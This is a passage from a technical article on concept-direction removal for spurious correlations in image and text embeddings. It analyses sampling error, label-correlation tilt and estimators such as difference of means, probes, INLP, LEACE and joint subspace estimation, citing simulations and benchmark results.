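This follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of 1/T is at least 1 divided by the average of T for any positive random T. This lower bound is the surviving fraction from the noise table, so the corollary gives 7% for three concepts and 95% for 512. The fraction stays below 100% for any k if the method removes only one vector.

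With several removed vectors, even the corollary can exceed 100%, because it still adds a term for each additional vector. With 512 concepts, a noise of 0.2 and 12 spurious vectors, it gives 139%. In the expansion, however, the additional vectors slightly reduce the spurious coefficient, since each contains some of concept s by chance. If all the vectors have the same fixed component and noise, the average fraction left after removal alone is the mean of sin²θ over draws, multiplied by (k − S)/(k − 1). The single-vector bound therefore holds for any number of removed vectors.

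Both results treat all k coordinates as equally noisy. *Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of edit to language models and allows a separate noise level for benign concepts. Its bound replaces (k − 1)σ²_insight with the sum of the noise variances over the other concepts. Suppose there are one spurious, one helpful and 510 benign concepts, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2 on the helpful concept and 0.01 on each benign one. The variances sum to 0.091, so about 8% of the spurious coefficient remains, compared with 95% if every coordinate had a noise standard deviation of 0.2. A larger embedding therefore leaves more of the spurious feature in place only to the extent that the estimate is noisy on the benign coordinates.

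A more basic limitation is that the theorems concern an average over noise draws. Suppose the tilt is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, with no benign error. If it is 0.5, removal leaves the frozen head with a helpful weight of 0.4 and a spurious weight of −0.2. If it is −0.5, these weights are 1.2 and 0.6. Averaging partly cancels the two errors in the spurious weight, and the average weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give 92.7% accuracy on the conflicting groups. But neither draw produces this classifier. In each draw, the error in the spurious weight lowers accuracy, and worst-group accuracy is 81.4%.

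A single draw differs most from the average when there are few concepts. With three concepts and a noise of 0.2, the spurious weight left in a head with weights of 1 averages 0.07, but a single draw typically differs from that by about 0.18. With 512 concepts, the average is 0.95 and the typical difference is about 0.01, so the corollary describes almost any single draw.

### A missing loss in Theorem 4.2

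Theorem 4.2 concerns a helpful coefficient α_r, which removal should leave alone and boosting should double. It assumes that the input's spurious coefficients are zero or negative and states that

E[A_r] ≥ (1 + γ_r² / (γ_r² + (k − 1)σ²_insight)) α_r

The published proof contains an error. Each removed spurious vector subtracts a sum of products from the helpful coefficient. After averaging, the only product left is α_r times the squared helpful component of that vector, divided by its squared length. The proof has α_s in place of α_r. Because it assumes that α_s is zero or negative, subtracting the term appears to raise the helpful coefficient, so the proof drops the term from the lower bound. With the correct α_r, subtracting the term lowers the helpful coefficient whenever that coefficient is positive. The average does not depend on the spurious coefficients, so the assumption about their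 sign is unnecessary.

This loss is the bird signal that an inexact removal takes out. The appendix bounds it correctly in Theorem C.2, which covers removal alone. *Alignment, Simplified* avoids the problem by bounding removal and boosting separately.

If all estimated vectors have the same fixed component γ and the same noise, the corrected bound for a positive α_r is

E[A_r] ≥ (1 + (γ² − Sσ²_insight) / (γ² + (k − 1)σ²_insight)) α_r

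With three concepts, one removed vector, one boosted vector, γ = 1 and a noise of 0.2, the printed theorem guarantees an average of at least 1.926 times α_r. The true average is 1.896 times α_r, so the theorem is false in this case, though its bound is less than 2% too high. The corrected bound is 1.889 times α_r.

The printed and corrected bounds differ more when there are many spurious vectors and few helpful ones. With 36 concepts, 12 removed vectors and one boosted vector, the printed bound is 1.42 and the corrected bound is 1.22. Boosting the other helpful vectors offsets some of the loss, because each of them also contains a little of feature r by chance. Counting these contributions replaces S in the bound with S + 1 − R when R is at most S. When R is larger than S, they offset the whole loss and the printed theorem holds. The error does not undermine the method, but the theorem does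 not show that removal never weakens the helpful feature.

### When the spurious feature has several directions

The cases so far have had one spurious direction, but Adila and colleagues also simulated a 36-dimensional space with 12 helpful, 12 spurious and 12 benign concepts. The class means had magnitude 1 on each helpful axis and 0.5 on each spurious axis, and the input noise was 1. Each estimated vector had a fixed component of 1 along its target concept and random components elsewhere. The researchers added vectors one at a time, and once every concept had one, they drew new vectors for the same concepts. Average and worst-group accuracy rose until there were 12 vectors, the number of dimensions in the helpful or spurious subspace.

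An exact concept vector removes only its own concept, so spurious axes that no vector covers keep contributing to the score. In a calculation with exact directions and class vectors that weight all 24 helpful and spurious axes equally, accuracy on the conflicting groups is 89.0% before any edit. Removing six spurious axes raises it to 98.3%, and removing all 12 raises it to 99.97%.

However, the simulation needs 12 vectors only because it aims each one at a single spurious axis. Its 12 spurious features always change sign together, so the conflicting groups differ from the aligned ones along a single direction, the sum of the 12 axes. Removing that one direction exactly would also give 99.97%. Each spurious axis is about 73 degrees from the sum, so by the sin²θ rule, removing one axis leaves 11/12 of the spurious weight along the sum. A direction fitted to the difference between backgrounds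 could capture the whole sum, whereas a text prompt about one aspect of the background may capture only part of it.

Extra vectors for the same concept can do harm if the method removes every direction they span. Two estimates of "water" differ only by their errors, so the plane they span contains a direction made entirely of noise, and removing the plane deletes whatever lies along that direction. In 36 dimensions, removing 35 such vectors would leave a single dimension. Averaging the estimates and removing only the result is safer and uses the same information. Averaging n independent estimates divides tan²θ by n, where θ is the angle error. With 512 concepts and a noise of 0.2, averaging 20 estimates would reduce the angle error from 78 to about 45 degrees and the surviving spurious weight from 95% to about 51%.

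Adila and colleagues tried this kind of averaging on Waterbirds. They asked a language model for concepts related to "land" and "water" and averaged the embeddings of each list, expecting the unrelated content to cancel. Removing the direction computed from the two original words raised worst-group accuracy from 29.6% to only 31.5%, while removing the direction computed from the averaged embeddings raised it to 55.1%. Average accuracy was lower with averaging, at 78.8% compared with 87.1% for the original words. The worst-group gain fits the prediction that benign noise makes removal ineffective. But they did not measure the angle error, and averaging may also have changed how much the direction overlapped with the bird features.

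## How many examples a usable direction takes

Averaging over more labelled photographs reduces the noise in an estimated direction, as averaging over more text prompts does. The number of photographs needed depends on the size of the embedding, the distance between the two backgrounds in it, and the number of examples with the rarer background.

### Three kinds of estimate

The simplest estimate is a difference of group means: the average embedding of images with water in the background minus the average embedding of images with land. It is random because another sample of images would have slightly different averages. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists a variant among the common choices. This variant subtracts the average of all the images instead of the average of the land images, which gives a shorter vector in the same direction.

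A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to tell water images from land images, and its weights can serve as the estimated direction. The weights depend on the sample too, and on training choices such as the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). They may not point along the difference of means, because a good classifier relies less on noisier axes. Suppose the two means differ by 1 on each of two axes, and the independent noise has variance 1 on one axis and 4 on the other. The best classifier then has weights in the ratio 1 to 0.25, which point 31 degrees away from the difference of means even with unlimited data.

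A difference of text embeddings is computed without images. The same network and prompts always give the same vector, so the random error comes from the wording, since a different template or a different answer from the language model gives a different vector. More images cannot reduce this error, but more prompts can if their errors are independent. The sample-size formula below therefore applies to a difference of means and approximately to a probe, but not to a difference of text embeddings.

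### The sampling error of a difference of means

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that gives the noise within each group a variance of 1 in every direction, so distances are measured in standard deviations of the noise. Let δ be the true difference between the two group means in these coordinates. If the noise is Gaussian and the groups are equally common, the best linear classifier has accuracy Φ(‖δ‖/2), which is 84% when ‖δ‖ = 2 and 97.7% when ‖δ‖ = 4.

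Take n labelled images, a share p of which show water. On each coordinate, the average of the np water images has variance 1/(np), and the average of the n(1 − p) land images has variance 1/(n(1 − p)). The two errors are independent, so the variance of the difference is

1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(n p(1 − p))

In d dimensions, d − 1 coordinates are perpendicular to δ, and the squared error over all of them averages (d − 1)/(n p(1 − p)). An appendix to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives this expression as an order-of-magnitude argument. Dividing by the squared length of δ turns it into an angle error:

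tan²θ ≈ (d − 1) / (n p(1 − p) ‖δ‖²)

With 768 dimensions, equally common backgrounds and ‖δ‖ = 2, the angle error is about 41 degrees at 1,000 images and 15 degrees at 10,000. At 1,000 images, the noise on each coordinate is only about 3% of the length of δ.

The three-feature model converts these angles into accuracy. At spurious strength s, its group means lie 2s apart on the spurious axis. Its noise has standard deviation 0.5, so ‖δ‖ is 4s, or 2 at a strength of 0.5 and 4 at a strength of 1. The table extends the model to 768 equally noisy dimensions and treats the error as purely benign. This is nearly right if each bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the estimation sample, because the typical tilt towards the bird feature is then only about 0.035 at 1,000 images and strength 1.

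| Labelled images | Angle error, s = 0.5 | Worst-group accuracy, s = 0.5 | Angle error, s = 1 | Worst-group accuracy, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 76.0% | – | 50.0% |
| 300 | 58° | 83.6% | 39° | 85.0% |
| 1,000 | 41° | 90.5% | 24° | 94.0% |
| 3,000 | 27° | 94.9% | 14° | 96.6% |
| 10,000 | 15° | 96.9% | 8° | 97.4% |

A strong spurious feature does more harm, but its direction is also easier to estimate. At strength 1, 300 images are enough to recover 35 of the possible 47.7 points. Estimating the direction precisely takes many more, because halving a small angular error requires four times as many images. At ‖δ‖ = 2, reducing the error to 20 degrees takes about 5,800 images, and reducing it to 10 degrees takes about 25,000.

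Applying the formula to real data requires a value for ‖δ‖, but the length of the estimated difference is too large because noise adds to it. With 1,000 images and a true length of 2, the estimated vector has a length of about 2.7, and using that length in the formula gives an error of 33 degrees instead of 41.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also assumes that the error is small compared with δ when it uses (d − 1)/(n p(1 − p)) as the squared length of the group difference left after removal. At 1,000 images, this approximation gives 77% of the original squared length, while the exact fraction, sin²θ, is 43%. At 10,000 images the approximation is harmless, giving 7.7% when the exact fraction is 7.1%.

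The projection studied so far is applied in the original coordinates, where some directions are noisier than others. There, the total noise variance perpendicular to the concept replaces d − 1, and the unwhitened distance between the means replaces ‖δ‖. Both versions of the formula agree in the three-feature model because its noise is equal on every axis.

### What a rare group costs

With 10,000 images and ‖δ‖ = 2, the angle error is 15 degrees when the groups are equally common, 32 degrees when one of them makes up 5% of the sample, and 54 degrees when it makes up 1%. Across these cases, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475 to 0.0099.

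For a rare group, n p(1 − p) is close to np, the number of rare examples, so extra images of the common group soon stop helping. With 500 water images and 500 land images, the error is 41 degrees. Unlimited land images would reduce it only to 32 degrees, about the same as adding 500 images of each kind.

The same thing happens when an engineer compares backgrounds within one class, for example to keep bird type out of the comparison. In the Waterbirds training set, if ‖δ‖ is 2, the direction estimated from all water and land backgrounds has a sampling error of about 25 degrees. Among waterbirds alone, only 56 images have land backgrounds and about 1,060 have water backgrounds, so the error rises to about 62 degrees.

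Hospital data in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* fit this pattern. The researchers edited embeddings of chest radiographs to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, removing the difference between tube and no-tube images within each diagnosis. Among patients without a collapsed lung, few of whom had a tube, a new linear classifier could still detect the tube in images from patients not used to fit the edit. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random image with a tube above a random image without one, was 0.65 for one encoder, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers fitted the edit on the same embeddings it was meant to clean, the AUROC was 0.50. This follow-up analysis was not part of their original plan. The second fit also used more images, so the comparison shows the effect of sampling error without isolating it.

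### Variability in real networks

A concept activation vector is a direction usually estimated by training a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from N random images. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) study how much this vector changes from one sample to the next. They find that the sum of the variances of its entries falls roughly as 1/N.

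For a difference of means this is exact and needs only a finite variance: the variability is the total noise variance of the random images divided by N. For logistic regression, a common type of probe, the proof needs four assumptions:

- The random images surround the average concept example in every direction.
- The classifier's intercept scales in a regular way as N grows.
- The distribution of the random embeddings has light tails.
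- The estimated vector settles on a fixed limit.

The theorem's central assumption is that the estimated concept vector converges to a limit. The theorem therefore describes how fast the vector approaches that limit, but it doesn't establish whether the limit is the true concept direction.

The concept examples stay fixed in this analysis while N grows, because labelled examples are scarce. Concepts in Broden, a widely used annotated collection, have about 50 examples on average. In the formula above, the error from the random images vanishes as N grows, but the error from the 50 concept images remains. With 768 dimensions and ‖δ‖ = 2, the remaining error is 63 degrees, even if redrawing the random images no longer changes the vector. When the researchers increased the number of concept examples instead, the vectors also became more stable.

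Random images are also an inefficient comparison group because some of them may contain the concept. If half of them show water, their average lies halfway between the averages for land and water, so the difference of means is half as long. Reaching the same angle then takes about four times as many images as comparing water with land.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the 1/N rule on image classifiers, a small network for income data, two text models and two models that combine images with text, with N between 10 and 300. They report approximate agreement throughout, but some estimators follow the rule more closely than others. A pure 1/N decline would reduce variability by 97% over this range. For one ResNet-50 layer, the fitted curves (of the form a/N + b) fall by 95% for the difference of means, 86% for logistic regression and only 37% for a probe trained with hinge loss, the default in the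 original software. They expect slow convergence in some settings because the theory applies to large N. They also find that the layer, the scaling of the features and the regularisation all affect the variability, so a sample size that suffices in one network may be too small for another. For bias mitigation, they recommend a difference of means with N as large as the budget allows.

Schnoor and colleagues also treat the concept examples as random, which matches the formula above more closely, and again find a 1/N decline, where N is the size of the combined sample. They focus on TCAV, the share of a class's images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class score. TCAV uses only the sign of each image's response, so for a concept with almost no influence, the signs can keep flipping between samples even when the vector hardly changes.

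The usual remedy, which Wenkmann and Garreau also recommend for TCAV scores, is to split the examples into several samples, compute a vector from each and average the scores. Schnoor and colleagues instead replace the sign with a smooth function and use all the examples to compute one vector. They derive a setting that matches the average score of the split method with no larger variance. Removal needs the vector, not the score, and both groups agree on using all the examples for one estimate of the vector. Splitting would not improve a difference-of-means vector, because averaging the vectors from equal parts of the data gives the same vector as using all the data at once.

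### Dropping a fifth of the data

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, compared the stability of five estimators of concept directions in language models. RAPTOR is a logistic-regression probe whose regularisation strength is chosen on validation data. They used three models and six datasets labelled for concepts such as sarcasm and sentiment, giving 18 settings. In every layer, they estimated each direction 20 times, leaving out a different random 20% of the training and validation data each time, and averaged the absolute cosine between all pairs of estimates. A cosine of 1 means that dropping data did not change the estimated direction, ignoring sign.

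| Estimator | Median of the layer averages | Range over the 18 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.99 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Gaussian Concept Subspace (a distribution over directions) | 0.95 | 0.89–0.99 |
| RAPTOR | 0.90 | 0.80–0.98 |
| Logistic regression, fixed regularisation | 0.81 | 0.68–0.96 |
| xRFM (a nonlinear predictor) | 0.70 | 0.60–0.82 |

The difference of means was the most stable estimator but the weakest classifier. Its accuracy, averaged over layers, was about 7 percentage points below RAPTOR's. Gao and colleagues want a direction that also classifies well, so they accept some loss of stability. For removal, classification accuracy is not the goal, and their result supports the advice to use a difference of means. (The xRFM directions are in rescaled coordinates, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the rest.)

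These cosines look more reassuring than they are, because any two runs share most of their data. On average, 80% of the examples in one run are also in the other. For a difference of means, 80% of the squared noise is then common to both runs, and the expected cosine is about

(1 + 0.8t) / (1 + t)

where t is tan²θ at the size of one run. Even a direction made entirely of noise would score 0.8. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle error of about 12 degrees for the full dataset, and the lowest value for the difference of means, 0.93, to about 33 degrees. These conversions are rough, since the published figures are rounded averages over layers. They also do not carry over to the probes, whose noise does not average in the same simple way.

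Gao and colleagues also provide some evidence that the ratio of examples to dimensions matters in real embeddings, as it does in the formula. They trained probes on varying fractions of the data and compared the accuracy with a prediction from a theory in which this ratio governs performance. The median correlation over 12 settings was 0.90. The test is fairly lenient because they report the best correlation over several regularisation strengths and computed the prediction from quantities measured on the same subsample.

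### Measuring the error without knowing the true direction

Splitting the data into two halves that share no examples avoids the overlap. Estimate a direction from each half, keeping the share of water images equal, and take the cosine between the two. Each estimate is the true difference δ plus its own noise. In a large embedding, two independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to δ, so the inner product of the estimates is close to ‖δ‖². The squared length of each estimate is ‖δ‖² plus the squared length of its noise. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

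cosine between halves ≈ 1 / (1 + tan²θ) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle error at half the sample size. Gao and colleagues derive the same relation for logistic probes in a simplified Gaussian model.

The full sample has half the squared error of each half. If c is the cosine, then

tan²θ for the full sample ≈ (1 − c) / (2c)

In the example with 1,000 images and ‖δ‖ = 2, each half has 500 images and gives a direction with an angle error of 51 degrees. The cosine between the two directions should be about 0.39, and the formula then gives the full sample's error of 41 degrees. Chance shifts the cosine by about 0.03, which changes the estimated error by only about 2 degrees. A cosine of 0.8 would mean a full-sample error of about 19 degrees. With only a few dimensions, the noise vectors are often far from perpendicular, so a single split provides little information about the error.

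The cosine measures the total angle but not the tilt. An engineer with a good estimate of the bird direction can also compare the tilts of the estimates from the two halves. Half the typical difference between these tilts, over many random splits, approximates the random error in the tilt of the full estimate.

Neither comparison detects an error that both halves share, because such an error moves both estimates in the same way. Agreement between the estimates can therefore be misleading when concept examples are scarce, as they are in Wenkmann and Garreau. Suppose someone splits the random images into halves of 10,000 but uses the same 50 concept images with each half. With 768 dimensions and ‖δ‖ = 2, the cosine between the two estimates is about 0.996, yet both are about 63 degrees from the true direction. Splitting the concept images too would expose this error.

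Splitting the data in half cannot reveal an error caused by how the data were collected. If water and waterbirds occur together throughout the dataset, the water direction estimated from each half leans towards the waterbird feature by the same amount. With a tilt of 0.5, the cosine between the two estimates approaches 1 as the sample grows, but both remain 27 degrees from the true direction.

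## When correlated labels pull the direction off course

This kind of error in the direction is systematic. It comes from how birds and backgrounds occur together in the data, so adding more images does not reduce it as it would reduce random sampling error.

### The tilt in a difference of means

In the two-axis model, take the average water image and subtract the average land image. On the spurious axis, the two averages are s and −s, so they differ by 2s. On the helpful axis, waterbirds have mean h and landbirds −h, so the average over any set of images depends on its mix of birds. If a share P of the set are waterbirds, the average is h(2P − 1). The water and land averages therefore differ by 2hβ on this axis, where

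β = P(waterbird | water) − P(waterbird | land)

Dividing the helpful component by the spurious one gives the tilt:

ε = βh/s

Suppose both bird types are equally common and 95% of each appear on their usual background. Then β = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and with h = s = 1 the tilt is 0.9, an angle error of 42 degrees. Under the frozen-head formula, removal raises accuracy on the conflicting groups from 50% to 99.8% but lowers it on the aligned groups from 99.8% to 55.9%. Worst-group accuracy therefore rises by only 6 points out of a possible 47.7. The table gives the results for weaker correlations.

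| Agreement between bird and background | Tilt | Aligned groups | Conflicting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 86.7% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 75.4% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 62.3% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 55.9% | 99.8% |

Removal makes the average scores of the two backgrounds equal. The score after removal is p − εq, which averages βh − εs = 0 over the water images and also averages zero over the land images. But most water images show waterbirds, so the averages can match only if a water background lowers the waterbird score. Comparing average scores across backgrounds in the same correlated data would not reveal this error.

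The tilt, βh/s, is larger when the spurious feature is weaker, because s is in the denominator. At s = 0.5 the tilt is 1.8, well past the inversion point of a head with equal weights, and accuracy on the conflicting groups falls from 76% to 3.3%. A head trained on almost no conflicting examples does not invert, because its inversion point is h/s and the tilt stays below that as long as β is below 1.

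Real networks show the same reversal between groups. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* includes tests of LEACE, a removal method that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the concept. The researchers finetuned a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different levels of agreement between bird type and background, applied LEACE, retrained the last layer and tested on images without the correlation. At 50% agreement, accuracy after LEACE was between 88.7% and 92.1% in all four groups. At 90% agreement, accuracy without removal was 98.4% and 92.0% in the aligned groups and 77.5% and 72.9% in the conflicting ones. LEACE lowered the aligned groups to 61.1% and 78.6% and raised the conflicting ones to 91.1% and 95.4%, so the lowest group accuracy fell from 72.9% to 61.1%.

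### Weighting the four groups equally

The tilt disappears if the bird types have the same proportions on both backgrounds. Without such data, an engineer can get the same result by averaging each of the four groups, then subtracting the mean of the two land averages from the mean of the two water averages. On the helpful axis, the two averages for each background are h and −h, so both means are zero and β is effectively zero, while the spurious component is still 2s.

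This requires a bird label and a background label for every image. Bird labels usually exist already, but someone has to label the backgrounds, and most of the images they label will have the usual pairing of bird and background. If 5% of images have a conflicting background and the two kinds of bird are equally common, finding 100 images for each conflicting group takes about 4,000 background labels.

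Equal weighting also increases the random error, because the small groups count as much as the large ones. In whitened coordinates, the variance of the estimate on each coordinate is

¼ (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄)

where the n's are the group sizes. At 95% agreement with equally common birds this is about 21/n for n images in total, compared with 4/n for the plain difference. The same random error therefore takes 5.3 times as many images. Discarding images until all groups are as small as the smallest would be worse, with a variance of 40/n.

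The next table compares the two estimates in the 768-dimensional model, with both features at strength 1 and 95% agreement. The worst-group accuracy without removal is 50%.

| Labelled images | Plain difference, aligned groups | Plain difference, conflicting groups | Equal weighting, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 92.7% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| 1,000 | 81.2% | 66.6% | 79.2% |
| 3,000 | 70.6% | 77.3% | 90.9% |
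| 10,000 | 62.7% | 89.9% | 95.9% |
| 100,000 | 56.9% | 99.2% | 97.6% |

With the plain difference, worst-group accuracy peaks at around 3,000 images and then declines. In small samples, benign noise weakens the removal, so the head keeps some of its original reliance on the background, which partly offsets the overcorrection. More data reduces the noise but not the direction's tilt, so this offset shrinks and accuracy falls.

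The joint-estimation paper reports a similar decline in simulated 20-dimensional data. It tested iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a probe for the concept, projects out its weights and repeats until no probe can predict the concept. At high correlations, INLP's accuracy fell as the sample grew from 500 to 10,000. The paper gives a somewhat different explanation, which is that with more data, INLP is more likely to detect that the task feature predicts the concept, and so to remove that feature.

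In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of the water images and 1.6% of the land images show waterbirds, so β is about 0.84. Equal weighting would remove the resulting tilt, but the 56 waterbirds on land would contribute nearly three quarters of the variance. If the backgrounds are 2 standard deviations apart, the random error would be about 47 degrees, compared with 25 degrees for the plain difference.

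The difference between water and land backgrounds has no tilt within either bird type, so an engineer can weight the landbirds more heavily than the waterbirds because their rarer group has more images, about 184. The best weighting reduces the random error to about 43 degrees. All of this assumes that changing the background shifts the embedding in the same way for both bird types. If it doesn't, the weights also determine which shift the removal targets.

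### Why a probe leans towards the task

The weights of a linear probe are also tilted by correlated labels, though not by the same amount. A probe gives less weight to an axis that varies a lot within each background. The helpful axis does so for two reasons: the noise, with variance σ², and the mix of birds, which adds h²(1 − β²) when both birds and both backgrounds are equally common. With unlimited data, the tilt of a least-squares probe is

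(βh/s) · σ² / (σ² + h²(1 − β²))

At β = 0.9, h = s = 1 and σ = 0.5, this is 0.51, compared with 0.9 for the difference of means. Removing the probe's direction gives a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 55.9% for removing the difference of means. The earlier advice to prefer a difference of means therefore depends on the groups being balanced. If balancing is impossible and data are plentiful, the probe does better in this model.

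Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use task features even without noise, when the background feature alone predicts the background perfectly. The formula suggests that the tilt vanishes in that case. The proof assumes that the concept and the task have separate coordinates, that the concept's own coordinates classify every training example correctly, and that the probe maximises its margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. On perfectly separable data, logistic regression approaches the same solution if training continues long enough.

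Suppose the nearest waterbird over water is at 1 on both the background axis and the bird axis. The nearest landbird over water is at 2 on the background axis and −1 on the bird axis, and the land backgrounds are mirror images of these. A probe that uses only the background axis has a margin of 1, while a probe with weight 2 on the background and 1 on the bird has a margin of 3/√5, or about 1.34. Neither probe makes mistakes, but training favors the second because its margin is larger, and that probe has a tilt of 0.5.

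If the landbird over water were also at 1 on the background axis, any weight on the bird would bring that image closer to the boundary, so the probe would use the background alone. The probe's lean toward the bird therefore depends on the examples nearest the boundary. Kumar and colleagues' lemma requires that the task features can separate the examples nearest the clean probe's boundary by concept label. This is likely when conflicting examples are rare, because few of them will be that close.

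Their experiments start from a classifier that does not use the concept at all, which they obtain by training on examples with a single value of the concept. A sound removal should leave such a classifier alone. They applied INLP with the classifier's head frozen and varied κ, the share of examples whose task and concept labels agree, from 0.5 (no correlation) upwards. The four datasets were:

- MultiNLI, where the task is to detect whether one sentence contradicts another and the concept is the presence of negation words.
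- Twitter-PAN16, where the task is to detect whether a tweet mentions another user and the concept is the author's gender.
- Twitter-AAE, where the task is sentiment and the concept is the author's race.
- A synthetic text dataset, where the task is to detect number words and the concept is sentence length.

On MultiNLI, INLP reduced the classifier to guessing at every κ above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. On the synthetic text, accuracy fell to 50% at every κ, and it fell faster at higher values. This happened even at 0.5, where the labels are uncorrelated, so correlation is not the only cause. Each projection also removes part of the representation, and enough projections remove all the information in it.

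Stopping early does not avoid the problem. On the synthetic text at κ = 0.8, accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, changing the sentence length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than in the original classifier, which ignored the concept. INLP had introduced the dependence, as the two-axis model predicts when a removed direction is tilted.

INLP's stopping rule also conflicts with the aim of keeping the task features. Kumar and colleagues note in their analysis of adversarial training, another removal method, that the task features alone still predict the concept with accuracy κ after a perfect removal. A method that continues until the concept is unpredictable in correlated data must therefore also remove task features. To get a clean probe, they train it on examples from a single task class, which sets β to zero, just as comparing backgrounds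 within one bird type does.

### Concept vectors trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept. Using a ResNet-50, they trained a probe for each of 148 object concepts, such as "horse" and "car", on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran each probe on more images without the object until it had misclassified 50 as positive. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives, so none of its training images contained the object.

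On held-out images, half of which contained the object, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the false-positive probes 74%. The two probes' vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine of 0.62, an angle of about 52 degrees. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

The 74% accuracy on new images is stronger evidence than the cosine, because noise cannot explain it. The first probe scored the false positives highly partly because of its random error, and both probes used the same negative images, so some of the overlap measured by the cosine is shared noise. The accuracy may not come from background alone, however, because a false positive for "horse" may be a cow, which also has legs and a coat.

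A second test replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% (measured in a repeated run of the experiment) to 55%, and that of difference-of-means vectors fell from 80% to 54%. The edited images look artificial, which may explain some of the drop. Probes trained to match an outline of the object were less accurate on normal images, at 63%, but fell only to 59% on the edited ones.

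Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also varied the number of training images per group from 10 to 250. Ordinary probes became more accurate with more data, while difference-of-means vectors did not. They attribute this to averaging. If a misleading feature appears in 99 of 100 positive images, the one exception hardly changes the mean. A probe can adjust its boundary to fit such exceptions, which is consistent with the probe's smaller tilt in the two-axis model.

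They suggest that difference-of-means vectors may still suit bias removal because they capture everything correlated with the concept. This helps when the correlated features are other parts of the background, such as reeds or a horizon, but it causes the failure when they include the bird.

### What pattern-based vectors correct

Research on probe weights recommends the difference of means for a different reason. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, study distractors, their term for anything in the representation unrelated to the concept. A probe uses distractors to cancel noise. If the background axis shares noise with a second axis, subtracting the second makes the background easier to read, so the probe gives weight to the second axis even though that axis carries no information about the background.

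Their alternative, the pattern-based vector, reverses the regression by predicting each coordinate of the representation from the concept label, rather than the label from the representation. With two label values, the vector is the difference between the mean representations of the two groups. Noise unrelated to the label averages out, no matter how it is correlated across coordinates.

To measure the benefit, they inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on some skin photographs. They found the true direction by comparing the same image with and without the concept. Pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction than probe weights were, on each of three datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network.

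They then used the vectors to correct networks that relied on the timestamp, by finetuning with a penalty on sensitivity along the estimated direction. When every test image had a timestamp, VGG16 classified 28% of them correctly before correction, 37% with the best probe and 69% with the pattern-based vector. For a ResNet-50, the figures were 51%, 69% and 71%, so the pattern-based vector's advantage over the best probe depends heavily on the network.

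Correlated labels still tilt the pattern-based vector, because averaging cancels a distractor only if it has the same mean with and without the concept. When waterbirds are more common over water, the bird feature has different means on the two backgrounds, and the vector includes all of that difference. Pahde and colleagues compare samples within a single class in one of their two-dimensional examples, which avoids the problem. They leave separating correlated concepts to future work. Pattern-based vectors and group balancing therefore correct different errors, and the equally weighted difference of means combines both corrections.

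### Estimating the background and the bird together

Joint subspace estimation (JSE) uses the task labels to correct the estimated direction itself, whereas some other methods constrain the removal to spare the task. JSE fits two logistic regressions at once, one for the background and one for the bird, and requires their weight vectors to be at right angles. If they were fitted separately on correlated data, each vector would tilt towards the other feature. The right-angle constraint prevents both from doing so, because turning the background vector towards the bird turns the bird vector away from the background. In the two-axis model, the opposing effects cancel and the tilt is zero when the features have equal strength and equal noise.

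A concept can occupy several directions, so JSE repeats this step in two nested loops. The inner loop finds bird directions and projects them out until none are left, which gives a background direction free of them. The outer loop removes that background direction and starts again. A direction counts as background only if it predicts the background better than always guessing the majority does, and better than it predicts the bird. Both tests weight the four groups equally. With a simple average instead, a bird direction could pass as a background direction because the labels mostly agree, and JSE did worse on Waterbirds at high correlations.

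The table gives worst-group accuracy at 90% agreement, measured on data without the correlation. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is sex. In this version of MultiNLI, the spurious feature is a pair of exclamation marks after the second sentence.

| Dataset | No removal | INLP | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.4% | 71.8% | 61.1% | 87.8% |
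| CelebA | 55.3% | 57.4% | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| MultiNLI | 49.7% | 48.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% |

On Waterbirds, JSE did as well when the labels agreed 90% of the time as when they agreed 50% of the time, where it reached 87.6% accuracy. It did worse than LEACE on MultiNLI, and the researchers suspect this is because finetuning the language model makes the two concepts overlap in its embeddings. But in a version of Kumar and colleagues' test on the same dataset, JSE was the only one of four methods that did not lower the accuracy of a classifier trained on data in which the exclamation marks never varied.

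JSE can tolerate some departure from the right-angle requirement. When the researchers set the two true directions 75 degrees apart in simulated data, JSE lost a little accuracy but still beat the other removal methods. It is a bigger problem if one label is much easier to predict than the other, because the second test can then assign directions to the wrong concept. In a simulation where the spurious feature was easier to predict, accuracy dropped at a correlation of 0.9 until the researchers added an offset to the test.

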